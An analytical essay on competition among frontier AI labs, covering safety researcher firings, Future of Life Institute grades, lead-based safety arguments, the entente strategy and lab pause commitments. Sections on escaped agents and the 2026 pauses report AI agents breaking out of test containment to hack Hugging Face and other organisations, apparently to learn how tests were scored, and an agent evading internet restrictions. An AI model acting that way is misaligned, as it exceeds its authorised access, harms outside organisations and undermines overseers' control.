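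Leike blamed a focus on products, but a company without rivals would also want to sell products. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, blamed the race. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that neither was acting responsibly, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. But Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best. The problem, he wrote, was that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

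OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the beginning of October 2026. They accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety, while OpenAI said it fired them for a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which was investigating a security incident at the company. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3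 AI safety researchers* (2026).

OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its full statement appears in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company didn't publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Neither side mentioned a rival's launch. Competition may still matter indirectly, because a company has more to lose from a leak when its competitors are close behind, which makes it riskier to let staff speak freely with outside reviewers.

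*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) provides the broadest testimony, drawn from more than two dozen anonymous people familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted them to stop training new ones. Employees who knew what a release could lead to feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

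Employees who resign or talk to reporters are likely to be more worried than those who do neither. Those who stay quiet may be satisfied, or they may have valuable shares and a confidentiality agreement. The number of complaints therefore can't show how common the worry is. Former employees' accounts of particular events are more useful, since the company can confirm or deny them.

### How independent reviewers grade the companies

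The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, grades the leading companies about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. The institute says the grades are absolute, so a company can't earn a good one just by being better than its rivals.

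| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, on a scale where a C+ starts at 2.3 and an A is worth 4.0. The reviewers were harshest about existential safety, meaning a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and no company got more than a D+ for it. They also criticised four of the leading companies for weakening their pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated the weakened pledges as the main news.

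Reviewers for the previous edition similarly found the companies' practices "far short of emerging global standards", according to *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The institute welcomed five companies' responses to its survey, which gave the public information it hadn't had before (Cumming, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, 2025).

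The grades have several weaknesses as a measure of safety. The institute relies mostly on what companies publish and can't verify their claims, so a careful but secretive company will score badly. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. The indicators include whether the company filled in the institute's own survey and whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use. The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026, before the summer's security incidents.

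The grades are even harder to interpret as a measure of what racing does. The three companies with the best grades are also at or near the front of the race. This could mean that companies further back cut more corners, as the weaker teams do in some versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model. But the leaders also have more money, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI saying they wanted to put safety first. According to the reviewers, Mistral's leaders play down the risks of advanced AI, and people who think a danger is small will spend little on preventing it whether or not they are in a race.

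Some grades have risen as competition has grown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the existential safety grades from the summer of 2025, when Anthropic had a D, Google DeepMind a D− and OpenAI an F. A year later, on the same four indicators, they had a D+, a D and a D+ respectively. Different reviewers may account for some of the rise, and the 2026 reviewers still considered the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". Companies can also do more safety work each year and still fall further behind what their models require.

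### Agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) escaped the environment meant to contain them during a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which OpenAI brought in to investigate, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of the month that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April.

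METR's finding concerns what the agents were trying to do, and Anthropic's explanation is that people set up the tests wrongly. Neither addresses whether haste played a part. Engineers make more mistakes of this kind when they are rushed, but also when the work is new, and few people had ever had to contain agents this capable. To blame the race, an investigator would need evidence that the company put off a proposed precaution to save time.

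OpenAI knew about the general danger before it ran the test but hadn't solved it. It told the Future of Life Institute that once models became highly capable at hacking, using them inside the company would be risky even if nobody misused them. It said it was speeding up its work on safeguards and already had a system for monitoring its internal coding agents. The institute had finished collecting evidence by early June, so the company wrote this only weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

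This makes the usual measure of haste, the number of days spent testing before a release, less informative, because the agents could do harm before then. OpenAI also told the institute that outside testers finished their work only after many OpenAI teams were already using the model internally. The company could have doubled the testing time before the public launch without making this earlier period any safer. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning say companies have often failed to deploy internal safeguards at all.

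Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came closest to blaming speed. Axios reported that he wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He was warning about the future rather than explaining what had happened in July. His warning is more credible because his own company leads the industry and he had a commercial reason not to give it.

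### Signs of more caution

Other evidence suggests that safety work has grown. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 in March 2024 was about 40 pages long, and its system card for Claude 4 in May 2025 was about 120. A longer document takes more work to produce, though it can still leave out an important test. Companies now also test models throughout development instead of relying on a final check before launch, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Companies still do most of this testing internally. In November 2026 Anthropic argued in published research that single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves over a long conversation.

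Outside testers have better access than they once did. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gives some testers versions of its models that don't refuse harmful requests, and lets those who need it see the models' written reasoning. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish what they learned before a release. METR published under these terms and said OpenAI's review hadn't changed its conclusions. Anthropic and OpenAI have also tested each other's models, which would be surprising if they cared only about winning.

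In its statement on the three dismissals, OpenAI promised to embed outside assessors in the company and said it was finalising the contracts. Six weeks later Zvi, in *AI #195*, referred to the company's new "somewhat embedded evaluators", so OpenAI had at least partly kept its promise. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR.

Companies have also kept models from the public. One was Anthropic's Mythos, which could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them without human help. In June 2026, Anthropic released a successor with more safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. OpenAI paused some of its training and shelved a release that autumn. Both companies gave up sales by holding back while their rivals sold similar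 products, which a company that always put speed first wouldn't have done.

But a company can hold back a product without slowing down in the race to AGI. It can still use the model internally, including for research on the next one, so only customers have to wait. An Anthropic spokesperson made a related point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Delaying training is better evidence of restraint, because it also delays whatever the company would have built with the model. Anthropic says it has delayed training, though it didn't say for how long.

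### What the companies would have done without rivals

Goldman writes that competitive pressure has already affected safety at Anthropic and OpenAI. She may well be right, but this is hard to establish. One of her examples is OpenAI's removal of an explicit ban on military uses from its policies in 2024, but a company with no competitors might have done the same to win government contracts.

Every frontier laboratory has close rivals, so there is no comparison group, like Hill and Stein's structural-genomics groups, from which to estimate how much a laboratory would spend on safety without competition. Investors want revenue sooner even from a monopoly, and some executives don't believe in the danger. Grey and Segerie list accidents and corporate indifference separately from race dynamics as factors that make AI more dangerous, and any of these could lead a laboratory to shorten its safety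 testing.

Outsiders have almost no figures on how much AI companies spend on safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. When Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month, he wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. By then OpenAI was disbanding the team. This is the clearest case of a laboratory promising a measurable amount of safety work and apparently not delivering it, although the reports don't establish whether the computing power went to keeping up with Google or to serving OpenAI's own customers.

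Figures for staff are no better. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at OpenAI working on the long-term safety of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His estimate depended on whom he counted. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety, Z.ai answered "10+", for a team that works on the safety of its current products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their teams without giving a number. Li Gan had to assume a figure, 5%, for the share of computing power that laboratories devote to safety.

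The share of computing power that a company devotes to safety could also mislead. Suppose a company's total computing power grows tenfold while the safety share falls from 10% to 5%. It then uses five times as much computing power for safety research, so the company can accurately report an increase while its critics accurately report a decline in the share. If the safety work needed grows with the size of the models, the company has fallen behind. If the main need is for a few good ideas about alignment, the increase may be an improvement.

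The most promising comparison would be within a single company, checking whether a laboratory tests its models for less time when a rival has just released one, much as Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist. This would require the start and end dates of each test, which companies could publish without revealing secrets about their models. Even then, there might be few periods without a recent rival release to use as a baseline, since the typical leader on Epoch AI's index has stayed in front for only about seven weeks.

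## The case for a careful builder getting there first

Every frontier laboratory has close rivals, and few laboratory leaders expect this to change. Many leaders conclude that the best remaining option is for a careful builder to stay in front. They argue that such a builder can use its lead to slow down for safety and that its rivals will copy its good practices. They add that if the builder is based in a democracy, its success will keep the technology away from dictators.

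### Spending a lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, made the best-known version of the argument in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that if the United States and its allies had a healthy lead, they could "cash in" some of it to get safety right.

Aschenbrenner expected the greatest danger during an intelligence explosion, when AI speeds up AI research. The leader might then have to stop for six months to make sure it could still control its systems, or switch much of its computing power to alignment research. A country two years ahead could pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead. A country two months ahead would lose first place a third of the way through the pause, and he thought it would almost certainly not pause at all. In Armstrong and colleagues' model,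 doubling a short lead likewise doubles the precautions the leader can take and still stay ahead.

OpenAI held the longest lead of recent years when GPT-4 spent about a year at the top of Epoch AI's index. During that time, OpenAI promised computing power to its superalignment team, and delivering it would have been a good example of using a lead to improve safety. But the team reportedly never received anything close to the promised amount, and OpenAI disbanded it about three months after losing first place.

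Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a slowdown at that time would have achieved little anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares alignment work on the 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn much more from them about how AI goes wrong. If he is right, a builder with a lead should wait until late in the race before using it to slow down. This view suits Anthropic, which spent those years scaling up its models, but it may also be correct.

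Anthropic has since delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the announcement, says the company wanted to protect the model's parameters better and improve its alignment. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than a hundred others. It was also trying out a rule to wait 14 days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it to help make the next one more capable. It plans to delay pretraining further if its safeguards aren't good enough by January.

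Six weeks is a long delay when the median leading model stays in front for only about seven. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Anthropic lost time to the delay, but this is only modest evidence for Aschenbrenner's argument. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei says makes up for some of the lost time. Protecting a model from theft is also good business. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before the announcement, so it could afford a delay better than most companies. Nobody outside the company knows yet whether the extra weeks will make the next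 model safer.

The larger difficulty is that alignment may need far more time than any laboratory has to spare. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. No American laboratory is a year ahead of the others. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. But several companies share the national lead while racing each other, so none of them can slow down much unless the others do too.

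### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic's strategy was never simply to finish first. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure leads rivals to adopt them. Other companies can use the safety methods it publishes, and its reports on risk help the public oversee the industry.

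Much of the pressure comes from recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If so, Anthropic could make AI safer without being the first to build AGI. But he admits that the strategy works better for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

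In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei called the years since he left OpenAI almost "a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running an AI company. His example was Anthropic's early investment in mechanistic interpretability, looking inside a model to understand why it does what it does. But the comparison isn't a clean experiment, because companies in a race to the top are supposed to influence each other. Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder whom Amodei credits with founding the field, had worked on interpretability at Google and OpenAI before Anthropic existed, so this research didn't begin at Anthropic and spread to its rivals.

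Safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, are a better example. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's account, although the British government had also asked the companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. The frameworks still exist, but their most demanding promises have not held up as well. Some pledges to pause now depend on what competitors do, as the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained, and such pledges no longer set an example for those competitors.

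A newer practice, giving embedded outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, spread faster. Anthropic promised it in September 2026, and OpenAI soon did the same. But Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have let evaluators in without giving them everything they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Zvi's main objection is that Anthropic's success gives rivals a reason to race towards superintelligence as well as a reason to copy its safety practices. He doesn't think the second effect makes up for the first, because he considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice of Anthropic's to get hired there, which could mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

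### Do customers, insurers and courts reward safety?

The race to the top will last only if being careful is profitable. Amodei says responsible practices sometimes attract customers as well as recruits, but he offers no figures. Customers can notice that a model leaks their data or ignores their instructions, but they can't easily tell whether its developer could control a far more capable successor, so they are unlikely to pay extra for that ability.

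Insurers could charge careful developers less than careless ones, but some would rather not cover AI risks at all, which would remove that reward for being careful. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies.

Courts can make a company pay for harming its users. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and the next month the company introduced parental controls for ChatGPT. Lawsuits are less useful against the largest dangers, because the damage could exceed everything a company owns. Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but he and Zvi think liability isn't enough to make AI safe.

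Amodei had already conceded that the market wouldn't be enough either. Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* quotes a passage from Amodei's January 2026 essay about the danger of AI systems acting against people's wishes. Amodei predicted that the commercial race would make this danger increasingly hard to work on, and wrote, "I believe the only solution is legislation". He is the best-known advocate of the race to the top, so his view suggests that the strategy can improve companies' practices without making them safe enough.

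### How much more careful the builder must be

A careful builder makes the world safer by entering the race only if its extra care outweighs the extra hurry it causes. Suppose that if it stays out, a rival builds AGI with a chance r of disaster. If it enters, the rival hurries and its risk rises to h. The careful builder's own risk is c, after any corners it has to cut to keep up, and it finishes first with probability q. As in the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Entering then makes a disaster less likely if

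qc + (1 − q)h < r

As long as c is less than h, this is the same as

q > (h − r)/(h − c)

The top of the fraction is the danger added by making the rival hurry, and the bottom is how much safer the careful builder is than the hurrying rival.

Suppose the rival's risk is 20% if it builds alone and 25% if it has to hurry. A careful builder with a risk of 10% needs more than a one in three chance of winning to make the outcome safer than if the rival built alone. If competition pushes the careful builder's risk up to 18%, it needs more than a 71% chance. At 20% or above, it can't make the outcome safer even if it is certain to win.

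A longer lead would help by lowering c, because the careful builder could take more precautions. The race to the top would help by lowering h. If rivals copied so many good practices that h fell below r, the careful builder could make the outcome safer even if it had no chance of winning.

Nobody has measured these numbers, and the evidence doesn't suggest a wide margin. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic an overall grade only slightly better than OpenAI's, and the two did equally badly on existential safety, the area most relevant to c. A founder's worries about safety don't reliably predict a company's grade either, since Musk's xAI got an F.

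### The entente strategy

Which country builds AGI first could matter even if the technology works perfectly, because its owner might use it to oppress people. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear lead in AI. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, scale up its AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Eventually, even its strongest opponents would be better off accepting the offer than continuing to compete. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

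Aschenbrenner gives the strongest reason for wanting a democracy to win. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might turn against them. Robots that always obeyed would remove the risk of a coup, and AI could watch every citizen for signs of dissent. A dictator with superintelligence might therefore never lose power. Anthropic also argues that automated repression could go much further than repression carried out by people, and points to the surveillance system the Chinese authorities have already built in Xinjiang.

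Anthropic also argues that American laboratories are more careful than Chinese ones. It says only three of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In tests by a US government centre, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The difference in protection against misuse is large, but it is weaker evidence about whether either country could control a superintelligence, which no laboratory has shown it can do.

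US officials often speak of AI as a race to win. The Trump administration called its 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race* and promised to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers". In September 2026 Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express.

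Aschenbrenner's plan requires the government in front to spend its lead on safety. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that the United States would, because the administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. That may be slightly too harsh, since the White House accord of September 2026 called for outside checks on AI companies. Rendall et al. also warn that China might attack rather than let the United States achieve superintelligence, and that an American monopoly could put a dictator in power in the United States.

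### Tegmark's reply

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who studies AI safety, rejects the entente strategy entirely and calls the contest a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both sides lose as soon as either finishes, even if a well-intentioned democracy finishes first, because neither can control what it has built. He believes the race to build AGI is one because researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

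Companies might reply that they have a plan for controlling AGI but don't want competitors to see it. Tegmark says he wouldn't believe them, because a company that lost the race would still much prefer its rival to keep control of its AGI, and so would gain by publishing any plan that worked.

He proposes that countries develop "tool AI", which people can control and which helps with specific goals, such as finding new drugs. Each country would set safety standards in its own interest, as it already does for medicines and aircraft. Before building AGI, a company would have to give the regulator a quantitative guarantee that the system is safe. Nobody can provide such a guarantee today, so companies could not yet build AGI.

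Tegmark's argument depends on his claim that AGI will arrive before anyone can control it. Supporters of the entente agree that loss of control is possible but expect to avoid it. One reader suggested that they also fear dictatorship more. He guessed that Amodei puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 25%, but the risk of permanent authoritarian rule at 50% to 75% if nobody acts to prevent it. Someone with those beliefs might reasonably accept some extra danger from AI. If the two outcomes are equally bad, racing is worthwhile as long as it reduces the chance of permanent dictatorship by more than it raises the chance of losing control.

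The entente also needs AI that can overwhelm a nuclear-armed state but still obeys its owners. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control such powerful AI. This question is harder to answer when the entente's supporters expect a more decisive victory, because that would require more powerful AI.

In 2024 Amodei wanted democracies to scale up quickly, but by September 2026 he wanted the industry to slow down. He still opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States, and he supports tighter chip controls, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The New Indian Express sees a tension between asking the United States to slow down and asking it to widen its lead. The two aims are compatible if chip controls slow China down even more, but they give China little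 reason to cooperate. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Anthropic has a strong case that China is a serious competitor. The Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, and China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories near the frontier. Its army buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories stay near the frontier partly by exploiting gaps in American export controls and training their models on the outputs of American ones.

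A country can compete hard in AI without racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet appear bent on such a race. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they say China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to get there first. They also doubt that the United States has raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips.

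Some of Anthropic's evidence supports them. Anthropic describes a Chinese programme called AI+, which aims to put AI to work throughout the economy, and a strong Chinese interest in robots. A government could want both without believing in superintelligence. Anthropic also warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A chip shortage limits what China can do, but it isn't evidence of China's intentions, because a government racing as hard as it could would presumably also want more chips than it can get.

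Other evidence counts against Rendall and colleagues. Anthropic says leading Chinese laboratories have begun to withhold their best models from open release, although they may only want to earn more from them. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". A secret government project would also leave few public traces, as the Manhattan Project did.

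Both sides have to consider possible bias in the sources of their evidence. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would benefit from the export controls it recommends. Rendall and colleagues have no such commercial interest, but two of them had already published an argument against racing.

Even Aschenbrenner didn't claim in 2024 that China was racing to superintelligence. He wrote that American companies had made a much bigger bet on AI, and predicted that China would make an extraordinary effort once its leaders understood what AGI would mean. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. For example, Aschenbrenner expected the US government to tighten security as AI improved, but it loosened its export controls. His prediction about China could still come true, but the public evidence shows only that China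 is competing in AI generally, not that it is racing to superintelligence.

### Can talk of a race start one?

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. They argued that such talk discourages cooperation and careful debate, and might start a real race. If American officials say they must beat China to superintelligence, Chinese officials have to consider that the Americans mean it. China may then start a programme as a precaution, which the Americans will take as proof that they were right.

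Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this conclusion and add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and that groups with privileged information have exaggerated foreign threats before when it suited them.

*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* helps create the dangerous world it claims to describe. It draws on Nathan Sears, who studied why twentieth-century governments failed to remove threats to human survival. Sears concluded that governments tended to treat these threats as dangers to their own nation, which called for military strength, rather than as dangers to humanity, which called for cooperation.

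Some evidence suggests that talk of a race affects American policy. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration and other critics of AI regulation warn that it would make the United States fall behind China. But these critics might oppose regulation anyway and just find China a useful argument.

To show that American talk had made China race, a researcher would need Chinese budgets or internal documents that changed after American statements and cited them as the reason. The timing alone would prove little, because American politicians talk most about the race when American companies release impressive models, and China could be responding to the models. The surge in Chinese spending after ChatGPT, for example, had a commercial motive unrelated to the speeches. The best test would be a period when American rhetoric became more aggressive but the technology hardly changed.

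Evidence from elsewhere makes the claim plausible. In the late 1950s, the United States hurried because it wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey planned to finish sooner when they imagined a rival. Researchers could ask officials and AI developers in both countries a similar question, though officials might not answer honestly about national security.

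## Attempts to slow down together

In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands how high the stakes are. Axios reported that AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they couldn't safely slow the race on their own, and were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain everyone. Since then AI companies have signed a safety accord and let in outside evaluators, and the United States and China have agreed to talk, but none of these agreements limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

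### Why a careful builder may not slow down alone

When a company slows down, it alone bears the disadvantage of falling behind, while everyone shares the extra safety. In Li Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when three laboratories race.

If one laboratory halves its research while the other two carry on, it finishes about four months late. This lowers its chance of winning the commercial prize from 33% to 27%, while the chance of catastrophe falls only to 72%. Overall, its expected payoff drops by about 1%. If all three halve their research, nobody falls behind, the chance of catastrophe drops to 66%, and each laboratory's expected payoff rises by about 35%.

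A laboratory that gave some weight to people outside the industry might well accept a 1% loss. But a laboratory that made a deeper cut by itself, reducing its research share from 50% to 10%, would finish ten months late and lose about 5%.

When a company slows down, its rivals might also change their pace. In Gan's model, they respond to a small cut in pace by slowing down a little if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory would have without it. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. Nobody has measured this ratio for the real industry, so a company can't tell in advance which response it would get.

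A voluntary agreement on a common pace wouldn't hold in the model either, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again once the others had slowed down. Governments use similar reasoning. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

### Promises about rivals

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

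In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader cuts its precautions because the runner-up might overtake it. A runner-up that kept OpenAI's promise would remove that threat. But OpenAI decides which projects are value-aligned, and its founders distrusted Google and, after two years, came to distrust each other. The promise also assumes that one project is clearly ahead, whereas the lead on Epoch AI's index changes often. OpenAI has never announced that it was acting on the promise, so nobody knows whether it would.

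The clause still has some formal standing. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained concessions, including one that requires the new corporation to adopt the Charter as its principles. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for public oversight of OpenAI, has asked the company to confirm that it is still committed to the clause and to describe how it has prepared to carry it out.

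*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) doesn't mention the clause. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is broader than the Charter's promise in one way, because several companies could stop together without first agreeing on a winner. But it is only a forecast. Altman doesn't specify what would trigger such a period or commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone.

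Safety frameworks deal with the opposite case, a careless rival. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. The October 2024 version added that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its contribution to the risk would then be small, and promised to be open about the danger and press the US government to act.

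OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. If it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to stop. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

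| Document | What the rival does | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Nears AGI first, and is careful | To stop competing and help |
| Anthropic's policy, 2024 | Passes a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards | Nothing firm: it may lower its own safeguards |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Nothing firm: it may adjust its requirements |
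| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Is ahead or close behind | No pause |

The companies reason as if they were in the two-builder game where a second builder adds no danger. This works fairly well for misuse, because a terrorist who can already get help from one company's unguarded model gains little from a second. It works less well for loss of control, because each new superintelligence may be another chance of disaster. The clauses also let the most careless company influence everyone else's standards, the opposite of a race to the top.

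OpenAI has also left its promise to halt development out of its legally enforceable safety framework. Its main framework, the Preparedness Framework, calls for halting further development when a model reaches a "critical" level of ability in hacking, biology and chemistry, or AI research. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain points out that violating the second framework can bring penalties under California law, but that it doesn't include the commitment to halt.

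### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's promise to stop faced its first serious test that summer. As GPT-6 Astra approached the critical level in hacking, OpenAI paused some of its training and testing. On 18 August, a few weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it announced new safeguards and a temporary slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

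Anthropic, whose own models had broken into three organisations, said at the end of August that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped again after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. This time it said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

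So OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped because of their own incidents or test results, and neither made its pause conditional on a rival's. The two pauses overlapped, but there is no sign that the companies coordinated. Other companies, including Google, kept releasing models. They prepare launches for months, so the timing doesn't show that anyone sped up to take advantage of the pauses.

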